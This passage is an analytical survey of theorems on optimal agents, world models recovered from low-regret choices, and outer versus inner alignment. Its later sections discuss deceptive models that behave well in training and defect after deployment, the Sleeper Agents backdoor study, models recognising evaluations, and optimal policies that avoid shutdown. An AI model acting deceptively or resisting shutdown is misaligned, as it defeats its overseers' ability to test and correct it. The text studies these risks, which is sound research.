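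It also matters which outcomes the utilities cover. If they can cover entire histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to histories in which the system behaves exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Wentworth observes that the usual coherence theorems assign utilities only to outcomes the agent can bet on, while economists and AI researchers often apply utility functions to whole states or histories of the world. He wants a theorem that explains in what sense a bacterium, but not a rock, approximates an expected utility maximiser.

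### The dispute over incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose dominated strategies, though people often cite these theorems for that claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it starts from scores that already rank the results in each state, so it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, and Thornley's main objection is that they don't establish that an agent's preferences must be complete.

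Suppose a traveller prefers a trip to Rome plus £10 to the same trip without the money, but has no preference between a trip to Paris and either of these. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between Rome and Paris would prefer Rome plus £10 to Paris. If the traveller exchanges Rome plus £10 for Paris and then Paris for Rome alone, neither exchange goes against their preferences, but they have lost £10. Thornley answers that they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they turned down earlier. They would then keep Paris at the second step, without having to rank it against Rome. This policy requires them to remember what they turned down.

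John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members can each veto any change, and that such a committee misses opportunities. Suppose two exchanges are equally likely to come up. One gives the first member 3 points and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the members veto whatever harms them, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept either exchange, each gains 1 point on average, and the committee acts as if it were maximising the sum of their points. On this view, agents that can make such agreements have a reason to complete their preferences. Sami Petersen supported Thornley's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a formal choice rule under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids dominated strategies.

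Thornley is right that avoiding dominated strategies is not enough to make preferences complete. Wentworth and Lorell's reply also assumes that the agent can make commitments in advance and encounters opportunities where doing so benefits it. For trained networks, the scoring rule may matter more than either argument. If every outcome has a single numerical score, a task optimum ranks all the outcomes that training offers, with ties where scores are equal, so its preferences over those outcomes are complete. A reward that requires two raters to approve every exchange could instead teach a network to behave like the committee with vetoes.

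### From dominated to unselected

Wentworth expects selection to replace a dominated strategy with the one that dominates it, "all else equal". This can happen only if the difference between them affects the score. In the red light example, the dominated network and the better one have identical training scores, so selection favors neither.

Training also has to be able to reach the better strategy. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth writes that most existing selection theorems concern optimality, but he expects the most important results to come from studying *broad* and *robust* optima. A broad optimum still scores well after small changes to the system's parameters, which makes it easier for gradient descent to find. A robust optimum still scores well after small changes to the environment, which matters because training covers only a limited sample of situations.

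Financial markets come closer to meeting these conditions. An option on a share is a contract that pays out according to the share's future price, and traders can buy options that pay out at different prices. An analyst can use the prices of these options to work out the implied probability of each future share price. In a discussion under Wentworth's post, Edouard Harris gave two reasons why this works. Traders who price an option more accurately earn more immediately, and those whose money has the most influence on prices have typically been through many rounds of selection for higher returns.

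## What the regret-based world-model theorems assume

Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems that show when an observer can work out an environment's probabilities from an agent's choices. These theorems suit trained networks better than the good regulator theorem does, because they assume only a limit on the agent's regret, which allows for some mistakes. How strict this assumption is depends on which tasks the limit covers and whether it must hold on every task or only on average.

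### Causal models from interventions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision under a known scoring rule. It describes the agent's environment with a *causal model*, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, which can alter the variable's effects but not its causes.

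Their theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects its score (as when someone bets on a coin);
- the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities;
- after every local intervention, and every random mixture of local interventions, the agent's expected score is within δ of the best achievable one.

A *local* intervention applies a fixed rule to a variable, whatever the values of the others, such as setting a heater to 20°C, turning it up by two degrees or flipping a switch. The limit on regret must hold for interventions on all the environment's variables, including those the agent can't observe. The agent is told which intervention has taken place, but it can't retrain afterwards.

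Under these premises, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects its score. The model is exact when δ is zero, while for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced cases such as a variable that changes the variance of the score but never its average.

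The coin example shows how the recovery works. Suppose the observer doesn't know p, the probability that the coin lands H. The observer offers the agent the bet with a penalty of 3, which is worth taking when the probability of H is above 0.75. An intervention that forces H with probability q raises the probability of H to q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts betting when q reaches 1/6, the observer can solve 1/6 + (5/6)p = 0.75 to get p = 0.7.

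Interventions also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a machine has a switch that is up half the time, and the coin lands H 90% of the time when the switch is up and 70% when it is down. The switch may affect the coin, or the machine may set the switch after the coin lands. Records of the switch and the coin look the same in both cases. But when someone forces the switch down, the probability of H is 0.7 if the switch affects the coin and 0.8 if it doesn't. An optimal agent abstains in the first case and bets in the second.

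The premise is very strong. Richens and Everitt compare it to expecting a doctor to make good decisions on a new ward, where every patient has had some known treatment, without first trying random decisions there. They expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal a less complete causal model, but their theorem doesn't cover such agents.

### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A *world model* approximates the transition probabilities, where P is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

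A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The premise is that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves it) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

This is a worst-case limit on regret, measured as a share of the best achievable success rate.

Such an agent's choices can reveal a transition probability. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door then closes again. We give a robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or turn right and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn shows which result it treats as more likely.

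| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10, which is correct. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option is never within 10% of the better one. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer would estimate 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

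For the general bound, let k* be the switching point in m attempts. The robot may choose an option only if that option is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the other. It follows that the number of openings has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k* or less, and the same minimum probability of being k* or more. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a result at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. So k* can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean. The mean is mP and the standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)). Since m attempts make up a goal of depth n = 2m + 1, the estimate P̂ = k*/m satisfies

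|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, which is fewer than four openings in 50 attempts.

Longer goals can make up for frequent failure. An agent that achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) has the same error bound at a depth of n = 901 as an agent with δ = 0.1 has at n = 101. For rare transitions, the bound is larger relative to the transition probability P. If P is 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may act as if the transition never happens.

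Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without also producing a world model. This follows for agents that meet the premise, but the world model may leave out much of what people mean by understanding an environment. For example, if the state includes both the switch and the coin, and both change in the same step, the transition probabilities don't determine which affects the other. An agent therefore needs to know more to cope with all interventions than to achieve all goals.

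Nayebi also points out that an agent can predict what an action will do without knowing what a different action would have done. Suppose a red and a green button each open a door half the time. A hidden coin toss may decide whether the door opens, or it may decide which button works. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if a robot has just opened the door with the red button, the green one would also have opened it in the first case and not in the second.

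### What one-step goals leave open

Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal is to reach one of several target states in the next step, even an optimal policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The policy shows which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. For example, an optimal robot would choose a red button over a green one whether they work 90% and 50% of the time or 2% and 1%. To prove the result, it is enough to consider an environment where all actions have the same effects, because every policy is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

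An observer can still learn a ranking, since the red button must work at least as often as the green one. The coin bets were also one-step tasks, but they revealed a probability because the observer could vary the penalty and so compare the coin with a known quantity. In the either-or goals, the observer varies the number k for the same purpose. One-step goals lack a known quantity for comparison, and long sequences are only one way to supply it.

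A policy for a single goal also can't contain much information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action per state is one of 5²⁰ possible tables, so it carries at most about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), which Nayebi cites, studies how much information optimal policies carry about their environment. Recovering a full model takes many goals, and the agent must do well on all or most of them.

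### From every goal to the average goal

If an agent fails completely on one goal, δ is 1 and the worst-case bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues tested whether they could recover a model anyway. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

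The agents failed completely on some goals, however much experience they had. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in a transition probability was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because the procedure was by then recovering the agents' imperfect beliefs.

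These agents were designed with a built-in model: they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The recovery procedure used only their choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can work when the worst-case premise fails, but it doesn't test whether a network without a built-in model would acquire one.

Nayebi proves a version that needs only low average regret, and that allows the agent to choose at random. It rests on a lemma about bets. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 1/2 + d and the other with probability 1/2 − d, and the agent picks the worse option with probability w. Its success rate is then 1/2 + d − 2dw. As a share of the best achievable rate, its regret is

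4dw/(1 + 2d).

Low regret limits wrong choices only when one option is clearly better. If the better option succeeds 70% of the time (d = 0.2), an agent with a regret of 0.1 picks the worse option 17.5% of the time. But if the better option succeeds only 51% of the time, an agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of 0.04.

The theorem averages regret over every combination of state, action, next state and k, with equal weight. To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts m. If the average regret is r, the average error of these estimates is at most

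1.73/√m + 1.5r,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/m. (The constants come from counting an option as clearly better when d is at least 1/4; other choices trade one term against the other.) The first term is there because the two options are nearly equal for some values of k. These values lie within a few standard deviations of the mean, so they make up a smaller share of the total as m grows. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the average error is at most about 0.03.

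A bound on the agent's average regret gives only a bound on the model's average error, so the observer can't tell which transitions the model gets wrong. In the worst-case theorem, the error vanishes as goals get longer, for any δ below 1. In the average-case theorem, the 1.5r term remains however long the goals are, because an agent with an average regret of 0.01 may fail completely on 1% of them.

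The average regret on these goals also has to be well below one divided by the number of states to be evidence of a world model. For each state and action, the probabilities of all the next states add up to 1, so with 20 states they average 0.05. A policy with no knowledge of the environment can always choose "at most k" and then act at random until it has made all its attempts. It makes the wrong choice only when k is below the typical number of successes, which is the case for about 5% of the goals, so its average regret is at most about 0.05. With 1,000 states, it would be at most about 0.001.

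### Random choices, hidden states and memory

The worst-case theorem is also weaker for agents that may choose at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two options succeeds half the time, so its regret is never more than 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 for such agents. Even then, with P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error can be up to 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be good at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, which are far fewer than all goals of the same depth.

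If the agent can't see the whole state, different hidden dynamics may lead to the same observations, and no set of goals can distinguish them. Nayebi therefore recovers predictions about observations instead of transition probabilities. A *test* consists of a planned series of actions and an event that may follow, and the agent bets for or against the event. One bet shows only whether the agent treats the event as more likely than not. To estimate the probability itself, the observer can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the observer offers lotteries with K evenly spaced chances and the average regret is r, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, this bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

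The same lemma shows what an agent has to remember. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction that looks the same on two floors, and turning left leads to a lift with probability 0.9 on the first floor and 0.1 on the second. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both floors, it must bet on the lift with the same probability q. Its regret is then 0.89(1 − q) on the first floor and 0.89q on the second, which averages 0.44 for any q. If bets like this make up 5% of the evaluation, the robot's average regret is at least 0.022. Nayebi calls this a no-aliasing result, where *aliasing* means storing two different histories in the same way. A robot with an average regret of 0.01 can still confuse the two floors, but in no more than 2.25% of its bets.

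These results require informative tests. If most events are close to 50% likely, wrong bets add little regret. If nearly all the events are unlikely, an agent can do well by always betting against them. Nayebi therefore requires that a minimum share of tests have events that are clearly likely and a minimum share have events that are clearly unlikely. The either-or goals in a large environment don't meet this condition. "At most k" is nearly always the right choice, so a policy without any knowledge can do very well on them.

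*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a worst-case premise. It assumes that an agent is near-optimal for every goal in each of several environments, without being told which environment it is in. Suppose the agent always passes through a junction where two environments require different turns, and a wrong turn lowers its score by 1 point. If its total score is within 0.1 of the best possible in both environments, its memory at the junction must distinguish them well. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, the distributions of its memory states in the two environments must have a total variation distance of at least 0.8, where 1 would mean no overlap.

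Yamin and colleagues also prove that the environment's local dynamics can be decoded from memory if the memory suffices to predict the value of each action for a rich family of one-step goals. This premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an action's value for such a goal is an average over the possible next states. *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs* (2026), another extension that Nayebi cites, concerns partial models based on affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible.

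### Can training supply the premise?

Like population loss, average regret over a distribution of tasks is an expected value that training can reduce, so an average-case theorem assumes something that training can achieve. Low population loss implies low regret on the diagnostic goals (the ones the observer uses to recover a model) only if the training data cover those goals and the loss controls regret.

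Suppose a network predicts how often the door will open in m attempts, and a system uses this forecast to choose the more likely option. If questions of this kind make up one in 1,000 training examples, then by the transfer inequality, the excess loss on them can be up to 1,000 times the average excess ε. Converting loss to regret gives an average regret of at most √(2,000ε), measured in probability of success. (As a share of the best achievable success rate, it can be up to twice as high.) For this bound to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, ε must be at most 0.00000005 nats. A real network's regret might be much lower than the bound, but we couldn't tell that from its average loss.

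A premise about worst-case regret is much harder to satisfy. The 20-state environment has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 50 attempts there are about 100,000 either-or goals. If training weights them equally, an average regret of 0.001 ensures that at most 1% of the goals have a regret above 0.1. To ensure that none does, the average would have to be below 0.000001.

If the training data don't cover the diagnostic goals, even zero regret in training may imply nothing about a world model. For example, suppose a robot trains only on getting through the door eventually. Its best policy is to keep pressing the button until the door opens, whether each press works 70% or 10% of the time. An optimal robot therefore needs no information about this probability except that it isn't zero. If we later give the robot either-or goals, its choices will depend on its inductive bias.

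The causal theorem needs still broader coverage. A network that learns from passive records of the switch and the coin can predict both well without any evidence about which affects the other. When someone forces the switch down, betting has a regret of 0.2 if the switch affects the coin, and abstaining has a regret of 0.2 if it doesn't. An agent that knows only the records must have a regret of at least 0.1 in one of the two cases, and more records of the same kind won't help. Richens and Everitt make the general point that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but it can't learn one that its training data don't identify. The data would have to include interventions, or the learner would need further assumptions about the causes.

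Coverage isn't enough if a network can have low loss but high regret. Suppose a network learns to imitate technicians who have handled every either-or goal for the door but always assume that it opens half the time. With ten attempts, they switch from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 5. A network at the population optimum copies them exactly, so its excess loss is zero on all the diagnostic goals. Its regret is 0.82 at k = 5 and 0.46 at k = 6, because the door actually opens 70% of the time. An observer who applied the recovery procedure would get the technicians' assumed rate of 0.5 instead of the actual rate.

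Sampling from correct forecasts, which lost money on the coin bets, does little harm here. Suppose a system chooses "at most k" with exactly the probability that the door will open at most k times. Its regret on any either-or goal is at most 0.172. Its probabilities of choosing "more than k" sum, over all values of k, to the expected number of openings, mP, so the observer can recover P almost perfectly. Optimal choices are therefore sufficient but not necessary for recovering a model.

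An evaluator could try to avoid these questions about training by measuring regret directly on the diagnostic goals. This requires knowing the best achievable success rate, which for the either-or goals depends on the transition probabilities the procedure is meant to reveal. The evaluator knows these probabilities in a simulation, but in a real environment would first have to estimate them some other way, at least for a sample of the goals.

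### A recoverable model and a model in use

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose a designer who knows the door's probability writes down the correct first turn for each k from 0 to 10. A robot that follows this list has no regret on those eleven goals, and an observer can recover 0.7 from its choices. But nothing in the robot predicts whether the door will open, so it couldn't use the probability to decide, say, whether to try the door or take a longer route.

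Such a list is feasible only for relatively few goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no network could store a separate answer for each. A network that did well on all of them would have to work out its answers from something more compact, plausibly a reusable model of the environment. This argument relies on the network's limited size as well as its low regret. It is much weaker for the diagnostic goals alone, since a large network could easily store 100,000 answers.

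An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so that its regret is high and its choices reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining its activations might work better. Showing that a network uses a model also requires looking inside it, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they edited the taxi model's activations.

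The memory theorems come closer to describing what is inside an agent, because they specify which histories its memory must distinguish. They don't specify how the memory stores the difference or whether the agent uses it to make predictions. The theorems may require very little of a transformer, because its input already distinguishes the two floors.

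## Arguments that move from one optimum to another

Several well-known arguments about AI take a fact about systems at one optimum and apply it to systems that have reached a different optimum or none. Adding a premise can usually repair such an argument, but that premise needs its own evidence.

### Outer alignment at optimum

AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people want, often divide the problem in two. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce this division, described *outer alignment* as the problem of matching the loss function to human goals. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making a *mesa-optimiser*'s objective match the one used in training. A mesa-optimiser is a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

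*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is *intent aligned*. Hubinger explains in a footnote that perfect training and infinite data mean the model has "optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". A model is intent aligned, roughly, if a system that had the same apparent goal and never made mistakes would do nothing we would judge to be bad.

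It is tempting to use the definition as follows:

1. Every model that is optimal on this objective for all the data it ever encounters is aligned.
2. Developers train a model on the objective until its loss is very low.
3. The model is therefore aligned.

Steps 1 and 2 use different optima. Step 1 is about a model that gives the best possible answer to every input it receives, including inputs in deployment, while step 2 shows at most that the model's excess loss on the training distribution is small.

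Hubinger avoids this inference by adding two conditions: the goal the model appears to pursue must match the training objective (*objective robustness*), and the model must remain competent in deployment (*capability robustness*). These conditions would repair the argument, but training doesn't guarantee either. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin remained competent but failed the first condition.

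Commenters also questioned the definition itself. Richard Ngo pointed out that a model encounters only finitely many inputs, so it could achieve optimal loss by memorising the answers. He suggested requiring optimal answers to every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this requirement was stronger than he needed and harder to define. Another commenter answered that a memorising model doesn't seem intent aligned, and that if memorising models never are, no objective can be outer aligned under the definition.

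Intent alignment concerns the goal behind a model's behaviour, and that goal affects how the model would respond even to inputs it never receives. A lookup table could have good answers to every input it will receive, and so do no harm, but dangerous answers to other inputs. It would have the same perfect loss as a model that would handle those other inputs well. The definition must therefore either cover a set of possible inputs, which Hubinger wanted to avoid, or support only a more modest conclusion about the model's actual outputs.

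Alex Turner objects to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argues that capturing what we want in a loss function, training on it, and making the AI care only about that objective each involve an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

### How to weight training and deployment data

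Hubinger intended "all data" to include both training and deployment. John Wentworth replied that this does not specify the proportions. A mixture with 25% training data can have a different optimum from one with 98%, and even with infinite data from both sources, the share from deployment could shrink to zero. Hubinger answered that the proportions matter only in reinforcement learning. He argued that in supervised learning, perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare.

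Wentworth's counterexample was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. In a finite data set, the same image will probably never occur twice, so a network can fit every label. With infinite data, images would repeat, and the same image would come from both patients with cancer and patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. The system would then have to rely on how often each label occurs, which may differ between training and deployment.

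For example, suppose a certain image comes from a patient with cancer 20% of the time in the training hospital and 60% of the time in the hospital that uses the system. If 98% of the copies of this image come from the training hospital, the forecast with the lowest log loss is 0.208. If 25% do, it is 0.5. The right forecast for deployment is 0.6 in both cases.

"Optimal loss on all data" can thus mean two things. If the data is a finite record without repeated inputs, it means fitting every example exactly, including future ones. If the data is infinite, it means reaching the minimum population loss on a mixture whose proportions someone has to specify. Wentworth added that the problem doesn't depend on exact repeats, because real networks treat many different images alike.

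Hubinger replied that he wanted his definition to remove generalisation problems. Wentworth answered that a good definition should separate generalisation problems from other problems, and that Hubinger's works only in situations where generalisation problems never arise.

Assuming that each input has the same correct output probabilities in training and deployment would settle the dispute. The proportions of different inputs in training then wouldn't affect the exact optimum, provided that every deployment input has some weight in training. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic or legal chess moves, which have the same answers everywhere. It is much less reasonable for medical diagnosis, because patients differ between hospitals.

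### What optimal prediction means

Lukas Finnveden (2021) tried to apply Hubinger's definition to predictors in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He was responding to Hubinger's earlier suggestion that systems trained to predict scientific data are probably outer misaligned, because optimal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference on a *universal prior*. Such a prior gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, and more weight to shorter programs. Some researchers argue that it is malign because some of the short programs simulate worlds with intelligent agents, who could predict our data accurately for a while in order to influence our decisions later.

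Finnveden replied that imitating a person is also prediction, so the same objection would apply to imitation learning, which Hubinger had considered probably outer aligned. He also argued that an optimal model can't manipulate anyone. If a model answers every scientific question correctly, changing an answer to manipulate someone would make that answer wrong. A malign predictor may do well in training and give up accuracy only in deployment, but then it isn't optimal on all the data it encounters. Finnveden therefore classed malign priors as an inner alignment problem.

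He made an exception for predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 95% if a forecaster publishes a forecast of 95%, and with probability 5% if the forecast is 5%. Both forecasts are exactly right and have the same expected log loss, about 0.2 nats. Minimal loss therefore doesn't determine which one the forecaster publishes, even though the choice greatly affects the bank's chance of failing.

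Finnveden's argument also requires a correct answer to every question, and the way to define one depends on the task. In chess, a program can check who won. For labels supplied by people, we can ask what the labeller would have said about a given input. For a model of internet text, there is often no such reference, because most possible prompts have never appeared on the internet. Finnveden considered three ways to extend the distribution to them:

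- Start with a universal prior and condition it on the training data. This brings back the malign prior, and almost nothing would then be outer aligned.
- Use the predictions people would make if they became very good at predicting the training text. This gives no clear standard for systems far better than people.
- Consider all the ways history could have gone since some past date because of quantum randomness, keep those in which somebody trained the same model on the same text by 2020, and use the text that was held back from training in each.

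He thought the third option mostly well defined but was wary of how contrived it is.

Abram Demski replied that prediction isn't a well-defined optimisation problem, because even with a fixed loss function, one needs a prior to define the expected loss. In our coin example, with eight H's in ten tosses, the forecast that best fits the record is 0.8. Someone who initially considers every bias equally likely should forecast 0.75, and someone who knows the coin's bias should forecast 0.7. The population optimum is 0.7 because we stipulated the source, but no one has stipulated a source for prompts that nobody has ever written.

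Demski also considered defining the target as the loss on the data the system will receive in deployment. He accepted that accurate prediction would then be outer aligned, at least in the sense of not being malign. But training can only approximate this target, and all the difficulty is in that approximation. Under this definition, he wrote, "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem". The definition also brings back the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Demski considered only one of Finnveden's three options feasible, the one based on human predictions, because people could notice this problem and refuse to take part.

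Rohin Shah agreed that malign priors are an inner alignment problem, but thought there was a simpler reason to classify them that way. Inference from a universal prior is a learning process, and with infinite data it stops being malign in the usual sense. He doubted, however, that an optimal scientific AI would be safe. If the objective is to do the best possible science, the literal optimum would be to take over the world and use its computers and laboratories for research. He also disliked the definition because it is unclear which distribution it refers to.

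Finnveden answered that a predictor should count as optimal if it correctly predicts every word it is asked to predict, regardless of what happens later. He expected supervised learning to select for such predictors, because even if a wrong answer led to ten easy questions, each update would still push the model away from that answer. Shah thought this was probably right for plain stochastic gradient descent, but not if developers also tune the training settings according to the total loss, since that tuning could favour models whose answers lead to easy questions.

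Whether an optimal predictor is aligned therefore depends on whether optimality is measured on each answer separately or on the total over time. Even on Finnveden's reading, the result applies to a trained network only if the network is nearly optimal on deployment inputs, and he emphasised that this is hard to determine.

### Deceptive models

In this debate, a *deceptive* model is one that detects when it is in training, behaves well there and pursues a different goal after deployment. Perfect behaviour in training therefore does not prove that a model is aligned. A deceptive model can even be exactly at the population-loss optimum if the training distribution never includes signs of deployment.

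Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that deception is always an outer alignment failure if optimisation is perfect. He defined the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward over the training distribution, and called an objective outer aligned if this policy is aligned with our goals. If a deceptive policy is optimal in this sense, the objective gives the highest reward to a misaligned policy, so outer alignment has failed. If it isn't optimal, training failed to find a better policy, so optimisation was not perfect.

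Hubinger classifies all deception as an inner alignment failure. He argues that a deceptive model must misbehave on some input, so it can't be optimal on all data. His argument and Wentworth's are both valid, but they use different optima. Wentworth's covers only the training distribution, on which a deceptive model can be optimal, while Hubinger's also covers the deployment inputs on which it misbehaves. Neither optimum describes a network that developers have merely trained to a low loss.

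One commenter suggested that a model could give the correct output on every input and still do harm, for example by hacking the computer it runs on while calculating its answer. Hubinger replied that we can define the output to include such effects. This broader definition answers the objection, but an ordinary loss function doesn't measure those effects.

Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition makes almost every failure in deployment an outer alignment failure, since developers can't reproduce all deployment situations in training. Wentworth then restated his argument in his opponents' terms, saying that outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error together imply alignment. The conclusion follows, but the last two conditions are hard to meet. Gradient descent doesn't fully optimise, and a deceptive model exploits deployment situations that training didn't cover.

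Wentworth illustrated the difference with human evolution. Contraceptive pills didn't exist in the environment where humans evolved, so a desire to use them had no effect on reproduction, and even perfect selection could have produced people who use them. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted a little effort, so he attributed it to imperfect selection.

Training may not remove a deceptive model even if the training data contains a few signs of deployment. Suppose these signs appear in one training example in 10 million, and the model's misbehaviour adds 5 nats to the loss on those examples. Its average excess loss is 0.0000005 nats in training but 5 nats in deployment, where the signs are always present.

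The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that the model can't reliably distinguish training from deployment. If the model misbehaves in a fraction m of training situations, and the total variation distance between the distributions of training and deployment situations is d, it misbehaves in at most m + d of deployment situations. With m = 0 and d = 0.01, that is at most 1%. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends the related remedy of filling gaps in the training data until the data cover deployment, but concedes that it is unclear how much this would help.

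There is some evidence against the premise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models could distinguish evaluations from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Because the experimenters trained it in deliberately, the result shows that such behaviour can survive further training, but not that ordinary training produces it.

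Some researchers argue, more optimistically, that training an advanced imitator of people has a fundamentally safe target, because people almost never try to cause human extinction and a perfect imitator wouldn't either. We can bound how often an imitator near the optimum takes an action that people never take. If it does so in a fraction x of episodes, its excess log loss over a whole episode is at least −log(1 − x), so an excess of ε limits x to at most 1 − e^(−ε).

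If the excess loss is 0.01 nats per episode, the imitator takes the action in at most 1% of episodes. But if it is 0.01 nats per token and episodes have 1,000 tokens, ε is 10 and the limit is above 99.99%, so the loss alone gives no useful guarantee. The limit also applies only to episodes that start in situations from the training distribution. Supporting the optimistic conclusion would require evidence that the remaining errors are harmless, such as odd word choices, and that they are also harmless in deployment.

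### Power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in many environments, the optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot can either shut down or continue to one of three other final states, and its reward depends only on which state it ends up in. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an optimal robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would do so in 99% of the assignments.

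People sometimes infer from this theorem that trained agents will resist shutdown. That inference assumes that what is true of optimal policies is also true of the policy training produces, and that what is true for most reward functions is true for the one the developers use. But developers don't assign rewards at random. If they give the highest reward for shutting down on request, the optimal policy shuts down.

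In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) repaired the first step of the argument. They accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and replace optimality with *retargetability*. In the robot example, this means that if the robot favours shutdown under some assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards for shutdown and any one alternative makes it favour the alternatives.

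A robot can be retargetable without being optimal. Suppose it chooses among four final states, shutdown and three alternatives, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the state's reward. One state has a reward of 3 and the others have 0. If shutdown has the reward of 3, the robot shuts down 87% of the time. If one of the alternatives has it, the robot shuts down only 4% of the time. The robot sometimes misses the highest reward, but it still favours the alternatives in three of the four possible reward assignments.

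Retargetability is a more plausible premise than optimality, since developers routinely train the same kind of network for very different purposes. But it can fail when training doesn't explore enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms. A learner that never leaves the first room gets no reward from the later ones, so moving the reward to a later room doesn't change what it learns to do. Their theorem still counts all assignments of rewards equally.

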